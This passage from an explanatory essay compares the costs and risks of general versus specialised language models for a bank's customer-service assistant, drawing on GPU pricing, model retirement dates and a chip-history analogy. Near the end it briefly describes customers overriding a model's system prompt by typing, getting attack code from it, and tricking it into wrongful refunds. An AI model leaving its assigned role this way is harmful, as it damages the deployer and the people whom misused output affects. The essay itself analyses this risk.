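4. Choose one or more small models for each task, considering ability, licence and memory needs.
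5. Fine-tune them on the examples, possibly by distillation from the large model.
6. Retrain the small models, and the router that chooses between them, as usage changes.

In the formula, most of the first five steps fall under F, and the sixth falls under M. The procedure assumes that the deployer already runs a general model and can learn from its traffic. The bank would have 100,000 examples in about a day and a half, but it would still have to remove personal data from them and find out which of the logged answers were right.

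### Idle machines

Belcak and colleagues accept that a specialised model may not be cheaper in practice. It serves one deployer's traffic, so its GPU is often underused, whereas a provider can keep a shared general model busy with requests from thousands of customers. Calculations in favour of small models also tend to leave out the cost of setting up servers and employing people to run them. Belcak and colleagues reply that scheduling software is improving and set-up costs are falling, but they conclude that "the jury is still out".

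NVIDIA has a commercial interest in whether specialised models are cheaper because it sells the hardware. If thousands of companies ran their own partly idle GPUs instead of sharing a provider's fully used ones, they would need more GPUs for the same work. But smaller models each need less hardware, which could reduce NVIDIA's sales.

Patil's measurements show that a rented GPU costs far more per token when it is underused. He rented an NVIDIA H100 at $6.98 an hour, or about $5,100 a month, and ran an 8-billion-parameter model on it at different loads. The model cost $7.60 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.31 at full load, about 24 times less. The bank's 2 million requests a month average only 0.76 a second. At that volume, its rented GPU would cost about 0.25 cents per request before labelling and engineering costs, roughly 16 times the total price per request with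 Haiku.

A busy GPU can cost less per request than even the cheapest API. Patil's test requests had 512 input and 256 output tokens, and each would cost 0.018 cents at Haiku's prices. His GPU cost slightly more than that per request at 10 requests a second and about half as much at 25, so it becomes cheaper than Haiku somewhere between 26 and 66 million requests a month. Patil himself compares the GPU with more expensive models, priced at $12 or more per million output tokens, and it was already cheaper than those at one request a second. He assumes that somebody else pays for the second GPU in the same machine, so a bank that had to rent both would pay double.

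Energy use per token also falls when more users share a chip. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that a small model on NVIDIA's B300 used 994 millijoules per token when serving one user and 347 when serving sixteen, although each user then waited three times as long between tokens. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for a start-up that is designing a rival chip.

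Published break-even figures vary widely, partly because they are based on different assumptions about load. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) found that a small open model on a $2,000 graphics card paid for itself in 0.4 to 3 months. As Patil points out, that analysis assumes the hardware is fully used during working hours. It also compares the small model with flagships such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus rather than with cheap general models, and some of those flagships performed considerably better than the small model.

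*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit et al., 2026) reaches a far less favourable result using a simpler version of the formula, which divides the $2,241 monthly rent of an older A100 GPU by the API's price per token. Renting the GPU breaks even at 3.7 billion tokens a month if the API charges $0.60 per million, and at 14.9 billion if it charges $0.15. The paper concludes that one GPU could never process enough to break even, since it estimates the GPU's capacity at 288 million tokens a month.

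That capacity figure looks far too low. In the same tests, 200 simultaneous users each received more than 20 tokens a second, or over 7 billion a month in total at the calculation's 70% utilisation. One busy GPU could therefore pass the lower threshold, but the bank would fall short because its new text and replies total only 900 million tokens a month.

### A test on a working system

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tests Belcak's proposal on Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system that calls a language model for five kinds of work: recognising what a user wants, classifying commands, controlling devices, planning automations and writing code. The study ran nine models on 280 test cases. The best all-round local model was statistically indistinguishable from the much larger Claude Sonnet 5 on everything except writing code, where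 it solved 40 of 50 cases and Sonnet 5 solved all 50.

"Indistinguishable" does not mean "equal" here, because with only 28 to 116 cases for each kind of work, the comparison could have missed a real difference. In device control, the two models differed on five cases, and Sonnet 5 was right in all five.

They then judged real requests to a live installation. With the hosted model doing everything, 39 of 43 requests succeeded, excluding three that hit faults elsewhere in the system. When the hosted model did only planning and code, the same number succeeded for 28% of the API spending ($0.70 instead of $2.47). With everything running locally, 35 succeeded.

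Much of the saving came from device control, an easy task on which a mid-sized local model got 95.7% of cases right. Device control accounted for 81% of API spending in the 280-case test because every request included a list of all the devices in the building, about 28,000 tokens long.

Kasnesis and colleagues used local models without fine-tuning them for the home. Their result is evidence that small general models can replace large ones at some steps, but it does not show what specialising them would add. They also count local calls as free, so the saving of about 4 cents a request in the live test still has to cover the cost of the machine.

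### When the specialised model wins

The bank could instead train only a classifier that labels messages, with code returning the answers that staff have written. If, for illustration, the labels for training cost $12,000 spread over a year, upkeep costs $3,000 a month and a small ordinary server costs $200 a month, with a negligible cost per request, the total is $4,200 a month. Compared with a frontier model at 1 cent a request, the classifier breaks even at 420,000 requests a month, and at 2 million it saves the bank nearly $16,000 a month.

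Most of that advantage comes from not writing replies. If the bank asked Fable 5.2 for only a label, too, with 100 tokens of new text and a five-token answer, each request would cost about 0.2 cents and the break-even volume would rise back to 2.1 million. With the small general model, at 0.1 cents per request, it would be 4.2 million, even if that model still wrote full replies.

The volume can also come from several deployers. A software company could sell the same banking model to ten banks that each send 2 million requests a month. Their combined load would be 7.6 requests a second, which Patil's single GPU handled without long delays, although busy hours might require a second GPU. Each bank would pay $3,000 of the $30,000 fixed cost and $2,000 for its requests, for a total of $5,000 a month before the seller's profit. That is a quarter of the frontier model's price, but more than twice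 the small general model's.

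## Why do deployers choose a general model when a specialised one would be cheaper?

The bank would save nearly $16,000 a month by sorting messages with a small classifier instead of a frontier model. Deployers in that position often rent the general model anyway. Most of their reasons concern costs that don't appear on a monthly bill, and several of those reasons apply equally to small general models and frontier ones.

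### Upkeep

Suppose the bank raises its foreign transaction fee from 2% to 2.5%. It can update a general model by editing one line of the fee schedule in the system prompt, and updating the classifier is just as easy because only one stored answer has to change. A specialised model that writes its own replies is harder to correct. If it learned the fee from its training examples, it may keep quoting 2% until the bank writes new examples, retrains it and tests the result. The classifier also has trouble when the bank adds a new product, such as a card for teenagers, because none of its eighty labels fits the new questions.

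The provider of a general model also improves it. When a better version comes out, the bank changes a name in its code and repeats its tests, whereas a specialised model stays as good as it was when its training ended. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a fork, a private copy of somebody else's software that is "cheap to create and expensive to keep" because its owner must update it by hand whenever the original changes.

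The comparison exaggerates the cost of replacing the bank's model when its base model disappears. The bank would still have its labelled examples, so training a successor would be cheap. It would first need a new base model that it is allowed to train, and it would have to test the result.

### Retirement dates

Renting a general model also creates maintenance work, because providers keep withdrawing old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets the minimum notice at six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets it at 60 days. According to the two schedules, recent versions have been available for less time than some older ones.

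| Model | Version dated | Retirement | Life in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |

At this rate the bank would have to change models roughly once a year. Each time, it would rerun its 1,000 test questions and probably adjust the prompt, since wording that worked with one model may not work with the next. Providers also change the interface. In October 2026 Anthropic removed three settings from its API, including temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies between runs. Code that sends them to the new version now gets an error. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which customers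 used to test models, to close on 30 November.

Nanonets, which sells document-processing software, argues that a steady 91% accuracy is better than 94% that may drop without warning, because staff can plan around a known error rate. Dated versions of a model partly solve this problem, since they should stay the same until the provider retires them. A bank can avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model on its own server, where no provider can switch it off.

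### Who still sells fine-tuning

The large providers took different approaches to fine-tuning in 2026. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers on 7 May and, on 2 July, to customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. In October, OpenAI removed fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and recommended replacing them with GPT-5.4 nano, which does not include the customer's training.

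According to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI told developers that its newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". A year earlier, the company had compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. OpenAI reported that, by April 2024, thousands of organisations had used its fine-tuning service to train hundreds of thousands of models.

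Microsoft kept similar services open for longer. It let existing customers go on training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September 2026 and run the resulting models until 31 March 2027 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run on Microsoft's cloud for a year after training ends. Microsoft also added several open-weight models to its fine-tuning service and reports growing demand. One customer, Docusign, cut its cost per document by more than half with fine-tuned models.

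For a time, Google's customers could not use supervised fine-tuning on any Gemini 3 model. During that period, one of them asked on a Google forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to replace a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down in June 2026. By July, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* illustrated the process with Gemini 3.5 Flash and recommended at least 100 to 500 training examples.

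Just before the year began, Amazon expanded its range with AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), which lets a customer take a partly trained Amazon model and mix its own data into the rest of the training. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computing power and earn money whichever model a customer runs on it. That may explain why they stayed in the business when OpenAI was leaving.

### BloombergGPT and its successors

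A specialised model can also fall behind. The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that it beat models of similar size on most financial tests and led by a wide margin at judging whether financial text was positive or negative.

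OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. On ConvFinQA, a test with chains of questions about figures in company reports, BloombergGPT answered 43% of the questions exactly right, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). Non-experts scored 47%, and GPT-4 scored between 69% and 76% without seeing any worked examples.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) attributes GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT to more parameters, more varied data and more computing power, so generality was only part of the reason. Bloomberg would have needed a budget like OpenAI's to compete on equal terms. It also chose an expensive way to specialise by training its model from scratch. *FinLoRA* (2025) notes that FinGPT, a cheap fine-tune of open models, later beat BloombergGPT.

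*InvestPhilBench* (2026) reviews the financial models that followed and finds that specialisation makes them much better at classifying text and picking out names, but that they still trail frontier models in complex reasoning. Specialisation therefore suits the bank's classifier, which only has to attach labels.

Some more recent comparisons favour specialised models, and others favour general ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model, had an F1 score of 15.8 out of 100. It beat the general model it was built from, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40.0.

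*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. The fine-tuning had changed how strongly the model relied on its existing knowledge, without reorganising that knowledge.

However, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found that the medical version of a 4-billion-parameter Google model scored 53.3% on 1,273 questions from a US medical exam, 6.8 points more than the general version. Giving the models relevant reference text made no significant difference to either score.

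*MedMeta* (2026) compared medical and general models from the same Google family, but tested them on summarising the conclusions of medical studies. The medical model did better when both worked from memory. When both had source material, its advantage was too small to be statistically significant. This is compatible with Buskila's result, because Buskila's reference text explained the answers to other exam questions, whereas a summary of studies depends directly on the material supplied. The bank's task is more like the summary, since the fee schedule contains most of the answers.

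*Medmarks* (2026), which tested six medical models, shows that a specialised model's lead over general models can be small and brief. On one part of its test suite, the medical model Baichuan-M2 had a win rate of 0.552. Its own base model had 0.500, but Qwen3 30B, a newer general model, had 0.559. On open-ended questions, Baichuan-M2 still beat Qwen3, by 0.476 to 0.413.

Specialisation usually helps when the specialised and general models share a base, but the benefit can disappear when the general model is a generation newer. A deployer that fine-tunes should therefore expect to repeat the work, and so assume a short service life, T, in the break-even formula.

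### The other 5%

Even if 95% of the bank's messages are routine, one of the rest might read: "Mum died last week and her card is still paying for a gym in Portugal. I have power of attorney, can I cancel it?" The classifier would probably file this under "foreign transaction fee". Replying well requires recognising a bereavement, knowing that a power of attorney normally ends at death, and explaining how to stop the payments. The next unusual message will need a different combination of knowledge, so nobody can list the combinations in advance.

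Suppose the classifier handles 99% of routine messages correctly and 40% of the others, while the frontier model handles 98% and 90%. Routine messages make up 95% of the 2 million the bank receives each month, so the classifier gets 19,000 routine messages and 60,000 others wrong, while the frontier model gets 38,000 and 10,000 wrong. The classifier makes 31,000 more mistakes in total (79,000 compared with 48,000), even though it is more accurate on routine messages. If each mistake costs the bank more than about 51 cents, perhaps because the customer then phones, the extra mistakes cost more than the $15,800 that the classifier saves.

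But this argument supports having a general model available, not sending it every message. If the classifier could recognise 80% of the unusual messages and pass only those to the frontier model, total mistakes would fall to 39,000 and the monthly cost would be about $5,000. Nanonets recommends a similar division for documents, with the 5–10% of exceptions going to a frontier model or a person. The hard part is recognising the exceptions, because the message about the gym mentions a card, a payment and a foreign country, just like thousands of routine ones.

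### Waiting to find out

When a bank launches an assistant, it doesn't know what customers will ask or what managers will want next. It may later need the assistant to answer mortgage questions, read uploaded statements or speak Polish. A general model can probably do all three after a change of prompt. Being able to decide later is valuable even if the bank never adds these tasks. Economists call this option value.

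The bank can estimate when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose it could build a specialised model now for an up-front cost of F, or use a general model for t months first and then build only if the task has stayed the same. Let s be the monthly saving from the specialised model, and p the chance that the task changes so much during those months that the specialised model becomes useless. Waiting gives up savings of t × s, but with probability p it avoids wasting F. Over the same year of service, waiting is therefore better if

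p × F > t × s

The specialised model in the earlier example cost $120,000 to build. If it replaces a frontier model that costs 3 cents a request because it reasons before replying, it saves $38,000 a month. Waiting two months to build it therefore gives up $76,000 in savings, which pays only if the chance of a major change is above 63%. If the frontier model costs 2 cents a request, the saving drops to $18,000 a month and the threshold to 30%, a plausible chance for a new product.

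Option value is a good reason to delay an expensive specialised model, but not a cheap one like the classifier. The classifier's labels cost $12,000, and before that cost it saves $16,800 a month over a 1-cent frontier model. Waiting two months would give up $33,600 in savings to protect $12,000, so waiting would lose money even if the task were certain to change.

Waiting also gives the bank time to collect training examples, but if nobody returns to the decision after two months, the bank will keep using the frontier model.

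### Launching and getting approval

Writing a prompt is quick, and few companies have people who know how to fine-tune well. Sawers recalls that even Jeremy Howard, who helped to invent the modern method of fine-tuning, said in 2023 that he still didn't know how to do it properly. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, who sees a split between a very small group of companies that train models constantly and everyone else, who improve the prompts, tools and tests around a rented model. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells software for that second approach.

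The quick start hides some of the work. Hasan and colleagues argue that a simple chat interface moves complexity to other parts of the organisation, such as data, compliance and specialist staff. Their example is Klarna, a payments company whose customer service assistant handled 2.3 million chats in one month of 2024, slightly more than the bank's. The assistant relied on decision software and compliance checks that customers never saw. A bank would need much of this work whether it chose a general or a specialised model.

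A provider that a company already uses has an advantage because the paperwork is done. If a bank's legal department rents a frontier model to review contracts, the bank has already signed an agreement, checked where its data goes and completed a security review. Its customer service team can use the same model under the same agreement, while a new supplier, or an open-weight model from an unfamiliar source, may need months of checks. This matters less to companies that already pay several AI vendors, as many did by 2026.

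Anyone who chooses a weaker model also has to show that it is good enough. The bank's 1,000-question test would contain about 50 of the unusual messages. If a model got 45 of them right, its true success rate on such messages could easily be from about 80% to 97%. A rarer type of question that makes up one message in 2,000 reaches the bank 1,000 times a month, but there is a 61% chance that the test contains none. An employee who picks the strongest model has much less to justify, although the test is just as uninformative about that model.

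### What providers gain from generality

Providers have their own reasons for selling one broad model to everybody. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) describes a provider whose potential customers will each buy only if the model meets their minimum quality. A better model keeps the customers with easy tasks and adds some with harder ones. The bank's assistant may have met the bank's minimum long ago, but the provider has to keep improving the model to win customers with harder tasks.

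Their cost formula also explains the advantage of selling to many customers. If a model has n parameters, training it on d tokens takes about 6nd calculations, and producing t tokens for customers takes about 2nt. The average amount of computing per token sold is therefore

6nd/t + 2n

The first part shrinks as sales grow, and the two parts are equal at t = 3d. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would reach that point after 60 trillion tokens of sales. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled more than that on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026, although a provider spends less on cached tokens than the formula assumes. Ten banks like the one in the example would take over 500 years to use that many, not counting their standing text. A company selling to banks would therefore fine-tune an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch. The formula leaves out the costs of staff and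 failed experiments, which further increase the advantage of a large market.

Generality also made the return on investment easier to predict. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a developer could forecast how much a larger model would improve on average, but not how much it would improve on a particular task. For instance, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while a model with 13 billion got 8% right and one with 175 billion got 80%.

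By 2026 the leading providers needed very large sales. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would together need annual revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion in ten years' time to justify what investors paid for their shares that spring. The range depends on the assumed profit margin and rate of return. Anthropic had also committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over about a decade, and would owe most of it whether or not customers used the capacity. Even an easy job like the bank's uses some of that capacity. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers to build AI systems with customers, which eases the staffing problem for those who choose its models.

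Prices and product menus also favour general models, though not always the top one. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* told developers to start new work with GPT-5.5, one of its stronger models. In August, OpenAI still described fine-tuning as a way to make a smaller, cheaper model excel at one task, even though it was closing the service. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google charges 1.5 times the base model's price to run a fine-tuned model, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Unless the fine-tuned model replaces a more expensive one, it saves money only if the tokens it uses would cost over a third less at the base price.

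When providers retire a model, they may recommend a replacement that is higher or lower in their range. OpenAI directs users of GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three sizes. Anthropic directs users of Claude 1.3, once its best model, to Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

### Which reasons will last

Of the reasons for choosing a general model, rare hard cases and the difficulty of testing for them seem likely to last longest, because both come from the variety of what customers write, which better training tools won't reduce. But these are reasons to want breadth, which a small general model also has. As small models improve, fewer unusual messages will need a frontier model.

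Providers' incentives should persist as long as training a leading model costs far more than any single customer could pay. Competition can lower the price of general models without changing that.

The option value of a general model will last for new products, but it fades for each product as its task settles. It also shrinks as specialised models get cheaper to build, because a wrong guess about the task wastes less money. How soon a specialised model becomes obsolete depends on how fast general models improve, so a fine-tuned model would keep its lead for longer if progress slowed. Purpose-built chips once had to keep ahead of general-purpose chips in much the same way.

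Upkeep is likely to become a weaker reason to choose a general model as software takes over more of the retraining and testing, though a deployer that relies on a provider's base model will still have to follow that provider's retirement dates. Scarce staff and slow launches should lose importance fastest. Amazon already sells a fine-tuning service that needs no labelled examples, only a way to score the model's answers, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) promotes it to companies without specialist staff. The 66% is Amazon's own average, measured against base models without the extra training, so it doesn't show whether a newer general model would have done as well.

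## What happened when general-purpose chips replaced purpose-built ones?

General-purpose chips replaced purpose-built ones because they were cheap and kept improving, and they gave devices abilities the devices didn't need. Specialised chips returned in large numbers only after general-purpose chips began improving more slowly. Buyers of specialised chips mostly wanted speed and lower power use, not security.

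The shift from purpose-built to general-purpose chips began in 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip that would only do a calculator's work. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) recount in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that Intel instead built a processor that could run any program, then programmed it to act as a calculator. That processor, the 4004, went on sale in 1971 and was the first of its kind on the market. Customers could give it a different job by changing only the software.

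### Cheap complexity

For most of history, a complicated device cost more to build than a simple one. In computing, the reverse is often true. A maker of general-purpose chips spreads the design cost over enormous sales, so a basic one costs pennies, while a simpler chip for a single product has to recover its whole design cost from that product. Manufacturers therefore buy the complicated chip and write software that makes it imitate the simple device. Thomas Dullien, then a security researcher at Google, called this the "anomaly of cheap complexity" in a 2018 talk. The Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel summarised the talk in *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, written for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy.

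Schneier (2022), in *August 2022 Archives*, gives the example of a refrigerator. Twenty years earlier, its maker would have designed a custom controller. By 2022, the maker would buy a standard microcontroller that came with internet software, Bluetooth, a microphone and a video port. Engineers tend to use those features because they are there.

A general-purpose chip imitates a purpose-built one only while its software works as intended. Dullien warns that the power of the underlying computer tends to surface as soon as something goes wrong. A listener's notes on the talk, CyberSecPolitics' *Security, Moore's Law, and Cheap Complexity* (2018), explain that software makes a simplified machine out of a complex processor, and that an exploit, a technique for abusing a flaw, gives access to the rest of what the processor can do. An attacker who runs their own code on the refrigerator controls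 a small networked computer, including a microphone that the old custom controller did not have.

The novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that nobody designing an electric motor would attach a bathtub just because one was available. Dullien cited this and added, "Software makes adding bathtubs, bouquets of flowers, and rocks, almost free."

### Voting machines

Appel applied the argument to voting machines, which only need to add up votes. The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018), a study of American elections, lists nine layers between the counting program and the transistors, including the operating system and the disk drive's own software. An inspector can confirm that the right counting program is on the disk, but any compromised layer could substitute another program when voting starts.

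Dutch campaigners had already shown that a voting machine could do more than count votes. In 2006, about 90% of Dutch voters used the Nedap ES3B, which was built around an ordinary 68000 processor. The campaigners said on their website that it could just as well play chess, and the head of the company that sold it replied that he would like to see that. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld, in *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, describe how they got some machines, worked out the hardware and made one play chess, though not very well.

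They also wrote a version of the voting software that reported false results. It chose whether to falsify them only when the election closed, so that it could report accurate results in anything that looked like a test. Installing either program meant opening the machine and replacing two memory chips. All 8,000 Dutch machines used the same key, and spares cost less than two euros online, so the lock offered little protection.

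Appel's team studied an American machine, the AVC Advantage, under a court order. According to CITP's *Report on the Sequioa AVC Advantage* (2008), the team could install fraudulent software in seven minutes by replacing one chip. The machine kept no paper record that might have revealed the fraud. The team also found that a virus could spread between machines on the cartridges used for audio ballots, without the attacker touching any of them.

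Neither machine was complex by modern standards. The Dutch one had 16 kilobytes of working memory, and Gonggrijp and Hengeveld found it easy to understand because it contained no custom components. These attacks are therefore better evidence about generality than about complexity. Someone with the same access could also have replaced a purpose-built counting circuit, but would have had to design and make a new one rather than copy a new program onto a standard chip.

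### Checking the result instead of the machine

Appel endorsed the National Academies' advice to use paper ballots marked by voters, count them with optical scanners and check a sample by hand. He did not recommend simpler voting machines, and the scanners are still general-purpose computers. When nobody has tampered with them, they count more accurately than people do. The National Academies point out that faulty software cannot alter the paper ballots.

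A risk-limiting audit examines enough randomly chosen ballots to make it unlikely that a wrong result will stand. Suppose a scanner reports that one candidate beat another by 55% to 45%. If the other candidate really won, the scanner must have misread more than 5% of the ballots. Officials draw 90 ballots at random and compare each with the scanner's record. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance that they find no error is less than 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. If they do find errors, they examine more ballots and may end up counting all of them. The sample size needed hardly depends on how many people voted.

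This remedy spread widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) reports that 96% of American ballots have a paper trail that voters can check, and that 49 states audit their elections. Sherman (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in January that only Louisiana still had machines without such a trail. Louisiana was among the states using the AVC Advantage when Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues (2009) published their findings.

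An audit protects the count but doesn't fix the machine's other weaknesses. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld could pick up radio signals from an unmodified Dutch voting machine several metres away and learn something about how people were voting, which a recount would not have fixed. Similarly, a bank could catch wrong fees by comparing a sample of its assistant's replies with the fee schedule, but that check could miss a customer using the assistant to write malicious code.

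### When specialised chips came back

Thompson and Spanuth attribute the dominance of general chips to a cycle in which sales pay for improvements and improvements attract new buyers. This cycle doesn't favour general products in every industry. In the 1910s, the Hamilton-Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive sewing machines and various kitchen appliances. A century later, household devices have their own motors, from tiny ones in hand-held fans to blender motors 350 times as powerful. Powerful motors stayed expensive, so no single design could serve every device cheaply. General chips, by contrast, improved so fast in performance per dollar that a specialised chip soon lost its lead.

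Their model compares two ways to spend the same money. A buyer can get one specialised chip and keep it for T years, or a series of general chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if

S ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT), where T = (m/2) × (1 + K/(vN))

- S is how many times faster the specialised chip is than the first general one.
- r is ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly improvement in general chips.
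- m is how long a buyer keeps each general chip, about 4 years.
- K is the fixed cost of designing and producing the specialised chip, about $30 million with older manufacturing technology.
- v is the cost of making one more chip of either kind, about $50.
- N is the number of specialised chips made.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average performance of the general chips over the T years, relative to the first general chip. With these figures, T is 2 + 1,200,000/N years.

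Suppose a manufacturer makes 167,000 specialised chips. Each costs $230, made up of $50 for manufacturing and a $180 share of the fixed costs. A general chip costs $100, made up of $50 for manufacturing and roughly $50 for fixed costs. The specialised chip is 2.3 times as expensive, so the buyer has to keep it for 2.3 times as long, or 9.2 years instead of 4. If general chips improve by 48% a year, their average performance over those 9.2 years is about ten times their starting level. To break even, the specialised chip must be about ten times as fast as the general chip is at the start.

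The table gives Thompson and Spanuth's minimum production volumes for two rates of progress, with the years of use that each volume implies.

| Speed-up from specialising | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 83,000 chips (16 years) | 15,000 chips (82 years) |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips (9 years) | 27,000 chips (46 years) |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips (3 years) | 81,000 chips (17 years) |

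Specialising pays when the speed-up and volume are large and general chips improve slowly. The exact thresholds are less convincing, because few buyers would keep a chip for 46 or 82 years. A company might pay a high price for a very fast chip and replace it sooner, but the model doesn't cover that choice. The main figures also leave out the cost of rewriting software. At an assumed $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program would add about $1 million to the fixed cost.

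According to American price statistics, chip performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and only 8% from 2008 to 2013. Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, but they could no longer make them run much faster without overheating.

Demand for specialised chips grew as well. In 2013 Google calculated that if people used its voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centre capacity. Instead, it designed a chip that could run only neural networks, at a fixed cost that experts estimated in the tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a gain equal to seven years of normal chip progress. By 2018, general processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip, and circuits for jobs such as graphics and motion sensing filled much of the rest.

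Some users could not switch to specialised chips. The later journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* lists users whose calculations gain little from custom hardware, users with too little demand to cover the fixed cost, and small users who cannot coordinate their orders. It adds that cloud companies can help by paying for a specialised chip and renting it out.

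General-purpose chips remained in use when specialised chips returned. A specialised chip often needs a general processor to control it, so a phone with a dozen specialised circuits can still run any program. Salesforce similarly combines fine-tuned models with a frontier model.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The comparison between chips and AI models holds for fixed costs, which providers of general models also spread over many customers. A software company that sells one banking model to ten banks spreads the fixed cost of a specialised model across them, just as a cloud company spreads the cost of specialised chips across small users.

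The comparison with chips also holds for rapid progress. If the price of cheap models kept halving every 1.1 years, the rate Du found, a specialised model that started out ten times cheaper to run would lose its advantage in just over three and a half years. A specialised chip would have kept a tenfold lead for nearly six years at the 2000–2004 rate of progress and for 30 years at the later rate.

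Chips and language models differ in their running costs. An unused microphone port adds almost nothing to the cost of running a refrigerator, and Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip cost the same to make once designed. With language models, the bank pays more for a larger model on every request, about 60 times as much for Claude Fable 5.2 as for Claude Haiku 5.5. The break-even formula depends on this price difference, which also gives deployers a reason to avoid excess capability. Refrigerator makers never had that reason, but it gets weaker as cheap models become more capable.

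The bank could also choose a small general model, an option between the one general and one specialised choice that Thompson and Spanuth compare. Chip buyers could economise in a similar way, since the ARM Cortex-M0, the chip in Appel's summary that costs pennies, is itself a small general processor. But a smaller chip isn't limited to fewer kinds of task, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given enough time and memory. That is why a voting machine could play chess. A small language model, however, may never solve a problem that a frontier model can, no matter how long it runs. Choosing a smaller model therefore removes some abilities, but the bank can't choose which ones.

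The comparison between chips and AI models is weakest on control. A refrigerator's program determines what its chip does, and an outsider has to find a flaw or open the case to change that. A customer can try to override an AI model's system prompt just by typing, and how reliably the model keeps following the prompt varies.

An attacker also gets more from a model than from a general-purpose chip. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld had to find a chess program, adapt it and fit it into 16 kilobytes, because the processor could run chess but contained no knowledge of the game. A frontier model can write the program itself, so a customer who gets past the bank's instructions only has to ask for one.

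## What can go wrong when a model can do more than its job needs?

Abilities that a job doesn't need do no harm while the model sticks to the job. For excess capability to hurt anyone, the model has to leave its role and then do something damaging with the abilities and permissions it has. A rough estimate of the risk adds up all the ways of leaving:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

- p is the expected number of times a month that the model leaves its role in one particular way, which is the chance per request times the number of requests.
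- h is the average harm each time, given the model's abilities and permissions.

### The bank's assistant, with and without account access

Suppose the bank's assistant can only chat, and the only bank document it can read is the public fee schedule. One request in 10,000, or 200 a month, gets it to write something unrelated but harmless, such as a Python script. A 1,250-token script costs 5 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price, so the bank loses $10 a month. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each month that a criminal uses serious help from the assistant, such as a working attack program, to do $5 million of damage. That adds $500 a month in expected damage. A small general model can give only weaker help, so the damage might be $50,000.

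The bank then lets the assistant grant refunds of up to $500. If customers trick it into 20 wrongful refunds a month, the bank loses up to $10,000 a month with either model, because granting a refund takes no special ability.

| Monthly expected harm | Frontier model | Small general model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated but harmless work | $10 | $0.13 |
| Serious help to a criminal | $500 | $5 |
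| Total without account access | $510 | $5 |
| Wrongful refunds | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total with account access | $10,510 | $10,005 |

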